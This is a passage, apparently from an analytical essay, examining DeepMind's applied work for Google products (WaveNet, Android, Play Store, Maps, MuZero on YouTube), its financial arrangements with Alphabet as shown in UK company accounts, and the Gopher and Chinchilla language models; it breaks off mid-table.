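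Google used this technology in Duo, its video-calling app. Calls travel over the internet in small packets, some of which arrive late or not at all. The existing software filled gaps of up to 20 milliseconds well but sounded robotic at 60 or more. *Improving Audio Quality in Duo with WaveNetEQ* (Barrera and Stimberg, 2020) describes a modified WaveRNN that continues the speaker's voice across the gap. It can finish a syllable but does not guess words, and it fades to silence after 120 milliseconds. It had to run on the phone because Duo encrypts calls from end to end. By April 2020 it was working in all Duo calls on Google's Pixel 4. Barrera and Stimberg report a positive effect on call quality but give no figures.

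### Who did the work, and what research came out of it

Eight of the nine people who wrote the 2016 WaveNet paper worked at DeepMind. The ninth, Heiga Zen, worked on speech synthesis at Google in London. Google also supplied the recordings, so the researchers had some contact with its speech teams from the beginning. But they mention no request from Google, and they also tried WaveNet on piano music and speech recognition. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the nine and later a leading figure in Google's AI products, told VentureBeat in 2019 that WaveNet had begun as a prototype for a core problem in AI research. The paper supports his account, though a DeepMind executive might be expected to describe the work that way.

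Turning WaveNet into a product took a little over a year. In *High-fidelity speech synthesis with WaveNet*, van den Oord, Li and Babuschkin (2017) divide the work into inventing the fast model and fitting it into the Assistant's systems. They call the second part "an equally significant engineering effort" by DeepMind's applied division and Google's speech team.

That year did use researchers' time. Eight of the nine researchers on the original WaveNet paper are also among the 22 on the Parallel WaveNet paper. An author list doesn't show how many hours each person worked, and some may have contributed very little, but DeepMind clearly did not just hand a finished invention to engineers. This is better evidence of displacement than anything in the cooling project, where the applied staff did most of the work.

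Speech researchers elsewhere took up the student-and-teacher method. In *Probability Density Distillation with Generative Adversarial Networks for High-Quality Parallel Waveform Generation* (2019), Yamamoto, Song and Kim, of the Asian internet companies LINE and NAVER, found the method difficult to train without extra penalties and proposed a different penalty. *Improving the expressiveness of neural vocoding with non-affine Normalizing Flows* (2021) extended the student network with more flexible transformations of the noise.

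But DeepMind soon moved on from the method. Chen, Casagrande and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Using WaveNet technology to reunite speech-impaired users with their original voices*. They wanted to recreate the voice of Tim Shaw, a former American football player with the neurological disease ALS, from about thirty minutes of old recordings. This meant adjusting a trained model to a new speaker, and the method's extra student stage, which WaveRNN did not have, made that harder.

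WaveRNN also makes the student model seem less necessary in hindsight. Kalchbrenner and colleagues sped up the original WaveNet from the benchmark of 172 samples a second to 8,000, a nearly 50-fold increase, just by writing better code for the same type of graphics processor. That was only a third of real time, so DeepMind still needed a new model, but it could have kept generating samples in order.

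The more general finding came from trying to generate speech on phones. For a fixed number of connections, a large network with most of its connections removed produced better speech than a small network with all of them intact. Kalchbrenner and colleagues expected this to matter for all kinds of neural networks. They might not have looked for it if they hadn't been working on phones, although many researchers were interested in smaller networks for other reasons.

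*Tacotron 2* (Shen and Pang, 2017) describes a system that Google Brain and another Google team built on the original WaveNet research. It learned to speak from recordings and transcripts alone, without the hand-designed language features that WaveNet had needed. Because it drew on that research, it does not count as a benefit of the year of product engineering.

Google's staff took on more of the work over time. Elsen, joint first author of the WaveRNN paper with Kalchbrenner, was at Google Brain when it appeared, and the other authors were at DeepMind. Six of the seven people Barrera and Stimberg list as the Duo project's core team worked for Google.

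## Android, Play Store, Maps and YouTube, 2018 to 2022

After WaveNet, DeepMind worked with Google teams on features for Android phones, the Play Store, Google Maps and YouTube. DeepMind and Google published full papers on the Maps and YouTube work, but only blog posts and interviews on Android and the Play Store. The YouTube project used MuZero, a program from DeepMind's research on games, while the phone features needed nothing so advanced.

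### Two features in Android Pie

In May 2018 DeepMind announced Adaptive Battery and Adaptive Brightness for the next version of Android, which Google later named Pie. DeepMind (2018) noted that its earlier work for Google had run on huge computer systems, but these features had to run on a single phone.

Adaptive Battery limits what apps do in the background. A convolutional neural network predicts which apps the phone's owner will open in the next few hours, and Android sorts the apps into "buckets", from active to rare. An app in the rare bucket can do little background work and has limited access to the internet, according to Android Developers' *Power management*.

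Android can also sort apps without a neural network, by how recently the owner used them. By default, Yamasani's *App Bucketing for Standby*, a change to Android's source code, moved an app down a bucket after 12 hours without use, again after two days, and into the rare bucket after seven. The network can move an app straight into the rare bucket, even just after it's used, if the owner seems unlikely to need it again soon.

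In VentureBeat's *How Android Pie's Adaptive Battery and Adaptive Brightness work*, Ben Poiesz, the product manager for these features, described how the project began. The Android team worked out how to restrict background apps with hand-written rules, then asked machine learning experts whether they could do better. DeepMind's network had to beat the rules by enough to make up for the power it used, and Poiesz said it did.

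In Pie's public beta test, overall processor use fell by a little over 5%, and by over 15% for some groups of apps. Background data fell by 10%. But these figures probably include savings that had nothing to do with DeepMind. Poiesz said that phones benefited immediately because Pie restricted apps that the previous version had not, and the hand-written rules would have done some of that too. Neither company published a comparison between the network and the rules, which would be needed to judge DeepMind's contribution. They also gave no figure for how much longer a battery lasted.

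Adaptive Brightness replaced a single curve, chosen by the phone's manufacturer, that set the screen's brightness according to the light in the room. Moving the brightness slider shifted the whole curve, so someone who wanted a brighter screen in the dark also got a brighter one in sunlight. In Android Pie, each manual correction became a training example for a model with only two inputs, the surrounding light and the owner's chosen brightness. The model could then adjust the curve for the dark without changing it for bright light. Murdoch and Wright (2018) explain in *Getting screen brightness right for every user* that the model trained on the phone itself, overnight while the phone charged.

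Murdoch and Wright, who were Android engineers, report that almost half of Google's testers made fewer corrections after a week, and that the total number of corrections fell by over 10%. The drop in the total is better evidence. The first figure is weak because about half of the testers might have made fewer corrections by chance even if the feature did nothing.

Even so, Android had changed several things at once, any of which could have reduced the number of corrections. The slider now set the brightness directly, on a scale closer to human vision, and the standard curve was brighter because the team had found the old one too dim. Poiesz said that total power use stayed about the same.

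### Recommendations in the Play Store

*App Discovery with Google Play, Part 2* (Balashankar, Koc and Guimaraes, 2016) described a deep learning system that the store's own team had built, without DeepMind, to recommend apps. By May 2017, DeepMind's Mountain View team, which worked on Google Play among other products, had grown to just over 20 people, according to Pulse's *DeepMind's army of AI researchers in Mountain View*.

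DeepMind's *Advanced machine learning helps Play Store users discover personalised apps* (2019) gives the fullest account of the Play Store's recommendation system, which had three stages. A candidate generator searched more than a million apps for ones that might suit the user, a reranker predicted which of those the user would prefer, and a final stage balanced several goals to decide what to show.

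The candidate generator learned which apps people tended to install after the ones they already had. DeepMind first built it with an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time. This was more accurate than the existing system but slow to respond. DeepMind then tried a Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, which performed better but took more computation to train. It settled on a simpler attention model, which gives more weight to some items in the user's history than to others and needs little computation to run.

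A model that learns from installations is biased toward apps the store shows often, because people can only install what they see. Suppose the store shows app A 10,000 times and 200 people install it, while it shows app B 1,000 times and 40 people install it. A has five times as many installations, but its installation rate is 2% and B's is 4%. A model trained on the raw counts would recommend A more often, which would widen the gap in installations.

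DeepMind corrected for this by giving each app an importance weight, which depended on how its installation rate compared with the median for the store. It did not publish the formula. If the weight is simply

importance weight = app's installation rate ÷ median installation rate

and the median is 2.5%, then A has a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 1.6. The weighted counts are 160 and 64, so A's lead shrinks from 5 to 1 to 2.5 to 1. In this version, the correction reduces the bias but does not remove it.

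DeepMind trained the reranker on pairs of apps that a user had seen together, where the user installed only one. The model learned to rank the installed app higher, whereas many ranking systems estimate the chance that a user will install each app separately. Training on pairs should also reduce the bias, since the user had seen both apps, though one may have had a better place on the screen.

The last stage maximised one main measure while requiring a set percentage improvement in others. DeepMind gives relevance and popularity as examples of possible goals for a recommendation system, but does not name the measures Google Play used. The system repeated this optimisation for every request because a user's interests can change. For example, someone who has just found a flat may switch from housing apps to home decoration.

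DeepMind explained its method and wrote that the work had led to "significant improvements" in the store, but it gave no figures for installations or user satisfaction to show how much better the recommendations became.

### Arrival times in Google Maps

Google Maps has to predict future traffic because a driver may reach a road half an hour after asking for directions, when rush hour has begun. The old system used linear regression, a simple statistical method, to predict the travel time on each short stretch of road separately, and then added up the times.

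*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes the replacement, which joins pieces of road that drivers commonly use together into "supersegments". Each has about 20 pieces, most of them 50 to 100 metres long, so a supersegment is typically one to two kilometres long.

DeepMind's first prototype used a separate neural network for every supersegment, according to Lange and Perez (2020) in *Traffic prediction with advanced Graph Neural Networks*. The results were promising, but covering the world would have taken millions of networks. DeepMind then switched to a graph neural network, which can handle supersegments of any length, so one network can serve many of them.

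In this kind of network, each piece of road is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if the roads connect. The network holds a list of numbers for each edge (e), each node (v) and the supersegment as a whole (u), and it updates them in this order:

e′ = f(e, v₁, v₂, u)

v′ = g(sum of e′ over the node's edges, v, u)

u′ = h(sum of all e′, sum of all v′, u)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two nodes that an edge joins, and f, g and h are small neural networks. After one round, the numbers for each piece of road reflect conditions on the roads next to it, and later rounds add information from roads farther away. The last round produces a travel time for the whole supersegment.

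The inputs include recent speeds, the usual speeds for that hour and day of the week, and the length and type of each road. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues used records of actual journeys for training, including 661 million trips across supersegments in Los Angeles. They trained separate models for journeys beginning now and in 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes.

Maps chains these predictions together. Suppose that the first supersegment on a route will take four minutes. The second would take three minutes for a driver who entered it now and five for one who entered it in ten minutes. The driver will enter it in four minutes, so Maps estimates

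3 + (4 ÷ 10) × (5 − 3) = 3.8 minutes.

It then looks up the third supersegment for a driver arriving 7.8 minutes from now, and so on.

The hardest problem, which academic researchers can often ignore, was that two training runs of the same model gave slightly different predictions. Small differences matter when millions of people use the results. To solve this, DeepMind used MetaGradients, a method from its own work on reinforcement learning, to adjust the learning rate during training. The learning rate is how far the network changes in response to each example. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues also averaged the network's parameters over time.

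The best-known results are reductions in bad predictions, which missed the actual travel time by more than a threshold the companies did not disclose. Bad predictions fell by 51% in Taichung, 43% in Sydney and 37% in Osaka. Lange and Perez described this as improving accuracy by up to 50%, which is easy to misread because predictions were already accurate for over 97% of trips, as Lau (2020) reported for the Maps team in *Google Maps 101*. If 3 trips in 100 had bad predictions in Sydney before the change, about 1.7 did afterwards. That difference affects many people at the scale of Google Maps, but most drivers would not have noticed it.

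Derrow-Pinion and colleagues also compared four methods on a week of real journeys in January 2021. The figures below are root-mean-square errors in seconds. This type of average gives extra weight to large errors.

| Method | New York | Los Angeles | Tokyo | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current speeds only | 130.1 | 154.2 | 211.9 | 127.5 |
| Historical speeds only | 154.8 | 171.3 | 250.3 | 138.6 |
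| Neural network without road connections | 119.8 | 139.0 | 182.7 | 109.4 |
| Graph neural network | 118.6 | 138.1 | 182.0 | 108.8 |

The graph network's error was between 9% and 15% lower than that of a simple estimate from current speeds. The DeepSets network in the third row used the same roads but ignored how they connected, and it did almost as well. Including the connections reduced the error by only about one second, or less than 1%. Most of the benefit seems to have come from using a neural network on whole supersegments, not from the graph. The table leaves out the old linear regression system, so it can't show how much of the improvement in Sydney or Taichung came from the graph.

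Computing demands limited what went into the product. A jam on a side street can spill over onto a larger road, as Lange and Perez note, and the researchers found that adding nearby roads could improve predictions slightly. But this made the graphs five to ten times larger, so the launched model covered only the roads on the route. Even with these smaller graphs, Maps could not run the network for each request. It kept a table of fresh predictions for about a million supersegments and used simpler models for quieter roads.

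### MuZero and YouTube

DeepMind created MuZero in 2019 as a successor to AlphaGo. It learned chess, Go, the Japanese game shogi and Atari games without being told the rules. Its neural networks learn to predict the result of each move, and it uses those predictions to search many moves ahead before choosing one. In December 2020, the BBC reported in *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube* that DeepMind was already trying MuZero on video.

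Compressing a video is somewhat like playing a game, because early choices affect later ones. YouTube uses a format called VP9 for many of its videos, and for each frame the compression software picks a whole number from 0 to 255, called the quantisation parameter. A lower number keeps more detail but uses more data. The video's total size is limited, so using more data on the first scene leaves less for the last. The software also builds many frames from earlier ones, so a poor early choice can reduce the quality of later frames.

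In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (2022), Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues gave MuZero control of this one number. It received statistics about every frame, the results for frames it had already compressed, and the target size.

MuZero lacked a score to maximize. Some videos are much harder to compress than others, so no single penalty for going over the size limit suits them all. When the researchers tried scoring MuZero on video quality minus such a penalty, it rarely came close to the target size and needed about 256% more data than the standard software for the same quality.

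Their solution was to have MuZero compete against its own record. For every combination of video and target size, they kept a running average of its past results, and scored each new attempt as follows:

1. If the new attempt or the average was over the size limit, MuZero got +1 for exceeding the limit by no more than the average did, and −1 otherwise.
2. If both were within the limit, it got +1 for quality at least as good as the average, and −1 otherwise.

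MuZero learned to stay within the bitrate limit first and improve the picture second. The average of its past results, which it had to beat, rose as it improved, and a win on a difficult video counted as much as a win on an easy one.

DeepMind trained MuZero on 20,000 short videos and tested it on 3,062 five-second clips from a public YouTube collection. At the same quality, the basic version used 4.72% less data than the standard software. The best version, which was also rewarded for making the file smaller when it could not improve the picture, used 6.28% less. It exceeded the size limit on 16% of videos, compared with 64% for the standard software, although most of the standard software's excesses were small.

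The 6.28% saving depends on how one measures quality. The researchers used PSNR, which compares the compressed picture with the original pixel by pixel, and MuZero had been trained to maximise PSNR. On VMAF, a measure meant to reflect how people perceive video, the saving was only 1.88%, and the basic version saved 0.53%.

DeepMind researcher Chenjie Gu told Kahn (*YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go*, 2022) that MuZero did badly on YouTube slideshows. Viewers care about the slides, but MuZero often used more data on the transitions between them because more was changing there. YouTube's engineers fixed this with hand-written rules.

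DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reported an average saving of 4% on live traffic. DeepMind said only that the system had been used on "a portion" of YouTube's traffic, but Anton Zhernov, another of the researchers, told Kahn that most of YouTube's videos used it. Neither company said how it had measured quality in the live test or what the saving was worth. At YouTube's size, 4% is a lot of data, and this is the clearest benefit to Google from any of the four projects.

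### Distance from DeepMind's research

The YouTube project was the closest of the four to DeepMind's long-term research. DeepMind presented it as part of its mission to solve intelligence, and hoped that a single algorithm could eventually improve thousands of different systems. Self-competition was also a modest research contribution. Others had proposed similar rewards, but Mandhane and colleagues knew of nobody who had applied them to problems with a limit of this kind.

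There are two reasons not to overstate the connection. MuZero's search was too slow for compressing videos, so in the tests the researchers used it only during training. Afterwards the system took the setting that its trained network rated highest, without looking ahead. The video project also seems to predate its use of MuZero. Colin Murdoch, DeepMind's chief business officer, told Kahn that his team had suspected that compression could be turned into something like a game. But eight of the people on the MuZero paper had already worked on a 2020 paper that used imitation learning for the same setting in VP9. DeepMind may have started with the problem and then tried its best algorithm on it.

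The researchers on the Maps project took their network design directly from a 2018 paper by DeepMind and two universities. Three of that paper's authors worked on the project, as did the MetaGradients paper's lead author. In Intel's *How Google DeepMind Turns AI Research into Application*, Murdoch joked that matching research teams with product teams was like running a dating service, and Maps was a successful match. But Baidu had also used graph neural networks in its maps, so Google could probably have found the idea elsewhere.

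The Play Store and Android projects were further from DeepMind's research. LSTMs, Transformers and learning from pairs were familiar techniques, and a good team at Google could have used them without DeepMind. The phone features mostly required engineers to make small models run with little computing power. This was difficult and new to DeepMind's product work, but it had little to do with building general intelligence.

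### How many people it took

No one has published the hours that DeepMind's staff spent on any of these projects, or the names of those who worked on the Android project. Poiesz said that the two teams worked on different floors of the same London building and that "a good number of people" took part on each side, but he could not give numbers. The Android work began shortly before August 2017, and the features launched a year later.

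The other projects have lists of contributors. DeepMind credited 17 people for the Play Store work, without saying which company each worked for. The Maps paper has 17 authors, 13 of whom did the work at DeepMind and four at Google, and the blog post adds five names. The YouTube paper has 19 authors, at least 13 from DeepMind and five from Google, and DeepMind's post adds three contributors.

The lists name 58 different people, three of whom appear on two lists. At least nine of the 58 worked at Google, so at most 49 came from DeepMind. DeepMind had about 400 people in London in 2017, according to Pulse. Even if all 49 had worked full time on products at once, they would have made up only about an eighth of a laboratory that size, and the projects were spread over several years. The estimate could still be too low, because it leaves out Android and anyone the lists omit.

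The lists also give some idea of whether product work took researchers away from their research. Most of WaveNet's original researchers had helped turn it into a product, but only two of the original MuZero paper's 12 authors, Julian Schrittwieser and Thomas Hubert, are on the YouTube paper. By 2022 DeepMind could put one of its main research results into a Google product without moving most of the people who had created it. The final training run was also small by DeepMind's standards, taking 15 hours on six of Google's TPU chips and 3,000 ordinary processor cores.

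## What Google asked of DeepMind and what it paid

No order from Google's management appears in the published descriptions of DeepMind's work on cooling, voices, phones, maps and video. The cooling and Android projects began with requests from people at Google who had no authority over DeepMind. By DeepMind's account, WaveNet and the Mountain View team were its own ideas.

On this record, DeepMind offered at least as much product work as Google requested. But it depended on Google's money, so the offers don't show that it was free to refuse. Its dealings with the executives above it and Google's takeover of a hospital app are better evidence of how free it was.

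### Hassabis and Pichai

Sundar Pichai became Google's chief executive in 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, the book documents significant tension between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017. The reviewer thought that Pichai came across as a bit short-sighted about AI, and that Google's founders understood AI's future better but were not active enough in the company to make up for his focus on the near term. Drawing on Mallaby, the Spectator's review, *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, also reports that Hassabis's freedom in London worked less well under Pichai, who was more focused on business.

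This account is probably closer to Hassabis's side than to Pichai's. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, though he also spoke to other people.

Pichai ran a company that depended on its products, and he could reasonably have asked what else several hundred expensive researchers might do for Search or Android. Google Brain had just rebuilt Translate in nine months, while DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies only £54m in 2017 and ran at a loss.

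Pichai seems to have thought AI was important. In 2016 he told Alphabet's shareholders that the world was moving from "mobile first" to "AI first", and early in 2018 he called AI more profound than electricity or fire. The two men probably disagreed more about what DeepMind should do in the meantime than about how much AI would matter.

Taking the long view did not always work out better for DeepMind, either. According to the LessWrong post, Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as mere engineering, and around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much AI models would improve as they grew, which left it behind for a while.

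Pichai also had limited power over DeepMind in 2017. Larry Page ran Alphabet until Pichai took over in December 2019, and Hodson described Page as the nearest thing Hassabis had to a boss. *Book review* names no product that Pichai demanded and Hassabis refused, so the tension is evidence of general pressure, not of an obligation to work on any particular product.

### Porat and the cost of the laboratory

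Hodson's 2019 article is the main source for pressure from Ruth Porat, Alphabet's chief financial officer, on subsidiaries that lost money. DeepMind's losses were large. Bloomberg News' *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) put the 2019 loss at £476.6m, 1.4% more than the year before, which makes the 2018 loss about £470m. Most of the money went on staff. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* reported that staff and related costs rose from £398m in 2018 to £468m in 2019, and that DeepMind had about 1,000 employees. That is roughly £468,000 per employee, though the total includes more than pay and the headcount is from a year after the costs.

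But Alphabet let DeepMind's expenses rise, from £717m in 2019 to £780m in 2020 and £1,254m in 2021. In 2019 Google's Irish subsidiary also waived a £1.1bn loan to DeepMind, along with the interest. If Porat's scrutiny had an effect, it was probably on how DeepMind presented itself and how readily it volunteered for product work.

DeepMind nevertheless had only a short guarantee of funding. When its directors approved the 2019 accounts, its parent agreed to keep supporting it for at least a year, and Google gave similar written assurances in later years. Subsidiaries that depend on a parent routinely get such assurances, and there is no sign that Google ever threatened to withhold one.

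### Streams and Suleyman's departure

Before ChatGPT, Google used its authority over DeepMind most clearly when it took an applied project, Streams, away from the laboratory. Streams was a phone app for hospital staff that Suleyman's applied division built with the Royal Free, an NHS trust in London. It checked patients' blood tests for signs of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and alerted a doctor or nurse. It used a standard NHS formula and no machine learning, so it was further from AGI research than anything DeepMind made for Google's own products.

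The Royal Free gave DeepMind access to the records of about 1.6 million patients. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the law, partly because it had not told patients enough about how it would use their records. DeepMind had promised that it would never link the data to Google's accounts or products.

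Because of that promise, DeepMind caused an outcry in November 2018 when it announced that the Streams team would join Google, which was setting up a new health division, Google Health. The team moved in September 2019, and DeepMind handed over its contracts with NHS trusts. City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses* called this a controversial takeover.

It is less clear who wanted the move. DeepMind presented it as a way to get Streams into hospitals around the world, which a research laboratory was poorly equipped to do. Hodson treated it as a worrying exception to Google's habit of leaving DeepMind alone. Both could be right, since Google could have imposed a change that some of DeepMind's leaders also found convenient. But Streams never spread to hospitals worldwide, and Google decided in 2021 to retire it.

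The transfer was probably a relief to the research division, because DeepMind no longer had to support a hospital app at all hours or satisfy regulators and hospital managers. It also showed that Google could move a whole team out of DeepMind, even one whose independence from Google had been a selling point.

Suleyman left DeepMind a few months later. He had been on leave since August 2019, and in December he announced that he was moving to a policy role at Google, according to the encyclopedia article *Google DeepMind*. His departure may have had little to do with losing Streams or with Google's product plans. He later said that in 2019 he had accepted feedback that he drove people too hard as a manager.

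His division at DeepMind did most of the early work for Google's products, but *Book review* describes him as the founder keenest to press Google for an ethics and safety board. By the end of 2019, the applied side of DeepMind had lost its leader and its best-known project outside Google. After that, it worked mostly on Google's own products, such as Maps and YouTube.

DeepMind's leaders also spent years seeking more autonomy from Google, without success. More autonomy might have given them the right to refuse product work, but without it they relied on the goodwill of Google's executives.

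### The UK company's accounts

The best public record of what Google paid DeepMind is the annual accounts of the laboratory's UK company, DeepMind Technologies Limited. The company's turnover consists of fees that other Alphabet companies pay it for research and development.

| Year | Turnover | Administration expenses | Turnover ÷ expenses | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £40m | – | – | Loss |
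| 2017 | £54m | – | – | Loss |
| 2018 | £103m | – | – | −£470m |
| 2019 | £266m | £717m | 0.37 | −£477m |
| 2020 | £826m | £780m | 1.06 | £44m |
| 2021 | £1,365m | £1,254m | 1.09 | £102m |
| 2022 | £1,081m | £1,010m | 1.07 | £61m |
| 2023 | £1,527m | £1,391m | 1.10 | £113m |
| 2024 | £1,325m | £1,114m | 1.19 | £174m |

The expense figures start in 2019, the last year before the company made a profit. Those for 2021 and 2022 come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), and those for 2023 and 2024 come from the latest report in that series, for 2024. DeepMind amended its 2021 accounts about two weeks after filing them, according to Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, so early press reports may give different figures for that year. The 2025 accounts were due by 30 September 2026, according to CompTrack's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*.

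### What changed in 2020

In 2020 DeepMind's turnover more than tripled and it made its first profit. City AM's *Google owned AI firm DeepMind turns profit for first time* took this as the first sign that the acquisition was paying off. (Its turnover figure of £868m must be a misprint, because its own figures for 2019 and for the increase add up to about £826m.) TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) concluded instead that DeepMind was becoming more closely tied to Google's business.

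DeepMind's expenses rose by only 9%, which suggests that the higher turnover did not come from three times as much product work, since that would have required many more people or much more compute. The share of expenses covered by Alphabet's fees changed far more, rising from 37% in 2019 to 106% in 2020, and it has stayed above 100% every year since.

The effect of that change can be estimated. If the 2020 ratio had applied in 2019, turnover that year would have been

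£717m × (826 ÷ 780) ≈ £759m

instead of £266m. The rise to £826m would then have been £67m, about the same 9% as the rise in expenses. On this calculation, the new ratio accounts for about £494m of the £560m increase, or 88%.

Alphabet had also reorganised DeepMind shortly before. According to Companies House, DeepMind issued new shares on 24 October 2019 and filed a solvency statement and a new statement of capital on 28 October. On 31 October it transferred intellectual property to another Alphabet company, and on 4 November a new parent, DeepMind Holdings, took control of it. These steps were so close together that they look like parts of one plan. Pichai had not yet taken charge of Alphabet, so the new arrangement was probably not his doing.

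The transfer of intellectual property may explain the change in fees. City AM linked the transfer to Google's takeover of the health work, but the sentence it quotes from the accounts is not limited to health. Corporate groups often have a subsidiary do research under contract. The company that orders the research owns the results and bears the risk of failure, and the subsidiary recovers its costs plus a margin. DeepMind's accounts since 2020 fit that pattern.

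The transferred property could have been valuable even though the accounts listed it at nil. DeepMind records research spending as an expense in the year it happens, so its own inventions may not appear among its assets, even if they are extremely valuable.

Alphabet also paid for most of the research before 2020. DeepMind's losses in 2018 and 2019 came to about £947m, and the loan that Google Ireland forgave was larger. The later accounts include a £1,115m "capital contribution" from the company's owners, which is almost certainly the forgiven loan. So in 2019 Alphabet paid partly through fees and partly through a loan it later forgave, and from 2020 through fees alone.

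### What the fees measure

The accounts for 2022 explain how DeepMind sets its fee. It adds a margin to the expenses of doing the work, so that, roughly,

fee = expenses × (1 + margin).

DeepMind's turnover exceeded its administration expenses by about 7% in 2022 (£1,081m against £1,010m) and 19% in 2024 (£1,325m against £1,114m). These percentages approximate its margin across the whole company. They may not be the contractual margins, because the accounts don't give the rate or list the expenses it applies to.

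The fee can't measure the value of product work because it depends on DeepMind's costs. Suppose that in 2022 another Alphabet company employed a researcher at a cost of £500,000 and charged this to DeepMind. At the year's average ratio of billings to costs, DeepMind would have billed about £535,000 and kept £35,000 as profit. It would have billed the same amount whether the researcher had saved YouTube a large sum or spent the year on a failed experiment. Alphabet as a whole would have earned nothing from these payments, since one of its companies would have paid another.

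The fee therefore pays for AGI research as well as product work. Since 2020 it has exceeded the company's total spending, including spending on any research that no Google product used. According to the 2020 accounts, as quoted by TechTalks, the revenue came from a service agreement with "another group undertaking", in the singular. A single agreement looks more like a way to fund a laboratory than a set of bills for work on separate products.

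The fees before 2020 covered only part of DeepMind's costs, so they could be a better guide to its product work. If Alphabet companies were then paying only for work they had ordered, that work made up at most 37% of DeepMind's spending in 2019. That is not far from the quarter of its staff who worked in the applied division in 2016. But DeepMind does not break down its turnover by customer or product, so outsiders can't tell what the earlier fees were for.

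Year-to-year changes in turnover are no better as a measure of DeepMind's work for Google. Turnover fell by 21% in 2022, and DeepMind attributed that year's fall in expenses to lower staff costs, including share awards. Cheaper share awards reduced the company's "sales" to Google, which could happen without any change in its work.

DeepMind's turnover fell by 13% in 2024, although Google was by then relying on the merged laboratory for its Gemini models. Staff and related costs rose from £826m to £1,012m. All other costs fell from £564m to £102m, which DeepMind attributes to lower charges from other Alphabet companies. Alphabet may have stopped billing the UK company for much of its compute, since technical infrastructure was part of the reason the company's expenses grew in 2019.

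The higher ratio of 1.19 also does not show that Google's product teams valued the work more. At the 2022 ratio, DeepMind's turnover in 2024 would have been about £1,193m, or £132m less. The extra £132m could reflect a higher margin, or a change in which expenses DeepMind adds a margin to. Some of the profits have also gone back to Alphabet, including a £175m dividend in 2023.

The company is also only part of Google DeepMind. It has no branches outside the UK, whereas many of the merged unit's staff came from Google Brain in California. It doesn't directly employ its workforce, and its equipment was worth just £176,000 at the end of 2024. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, an average of about 0.85 megawatts, which might power some offices but not the data centres that train models like Gemini. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) states that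 the merger had no impact on the company's operations, which may be true of its contracts and bookkeeping but poorly describes what happened to the people in its offices.

### The new mission statement

In its 2022 accounts, DeepMind described its mission as to "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". In its 2024 accounts, the mission was to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives". The new version drops science and "solve intelligence", the founders' best-known phrase, and its reference to billions of people suggests products on Google's scale.

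The description of the business also changed. In 2022 it was machine learning research and its application, "including" services to other Alphabet companies. In 2024 it was AI systems development "through" such services. These services, previously listed as one of the company's activities, were now described as the way it did all its work.

Both changes first appeared in the 2023 accounts, which a director signed in September 2024. The 2022 accounts still had the old mission, even though a director signed them in September 2023, five months after the merger. So the wording changed between those dates.

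The new description is not good evidence of when DeepMind's research changed. The company's directors in those years did not include Hassabis or any other founder, and lawyers and accountants may have shaped the text more than researchers did. The company had also been recovering its full costs from other Alphabet companies since 2020, so the description partly reflected an existing arrangement. DeepMind had already used similar language about billions of people when commenting on its 2020 results, saying that its research was powering products that improved billions of lives, according to the AI news site ActuIA.

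In November 2026, the description of Google DeepMind on its website still included a commitment to "solving intelligence".

A less conspicuous addition, to DeepMind's list of business risks, may be more informative because companies write these lists for a practical purpose. The 2022 list covered the market and the law. The 2023 list added the risk that other Alphabet companies might fail to attract and keep talented staff, which would harm DeepMind's ability to develop advanced AI "for group undertakings", meaning the rest of Alphabet.

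## From ChatGPT to the first Gemini, November 2022 to December 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. DeepMind already had two large language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and a chatbot called Sparrow, but had not released any of them to the public. Five months later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and in December 2023 the merged laboratory launched Gemini.

### Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow

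A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network estimates the probability of each token given the ones before it. WaveNet did the same with audio samples instead of tokens.

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), trained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. It beat earlier language models on roughly 81% of the tasks that allowed a comparison. Making the model larger helped most with reading comprehension and fact-checking, and less with logic and mathematics. It also made the model more likely to answer a toxic prompt with toxic text.

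Chinchilla came from a question about how to spend a fixed amount of compute. Training takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With C fixed, a model twice as large can learn from only half as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best balance. One of their three methods fitted this formula to the results:

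L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting text. E is the part of that error that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. The researchers estimated A, B, E, α and β from the training runs, then looked for the N and D that gave the lowest error for each budget.

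All three methods showed that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, both should be about 3.2 times larger. Under an influential 2020 estimate, the model would have been 5.5 times larger, with only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the learning rate, which should fall during training. The earlier researchers had used one schedule for every run and taken some measurements partway through, before the rate had fallen far enough, which understated how well short runs could perform.

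Most large models of the time had therefore learned from too little text for their size:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
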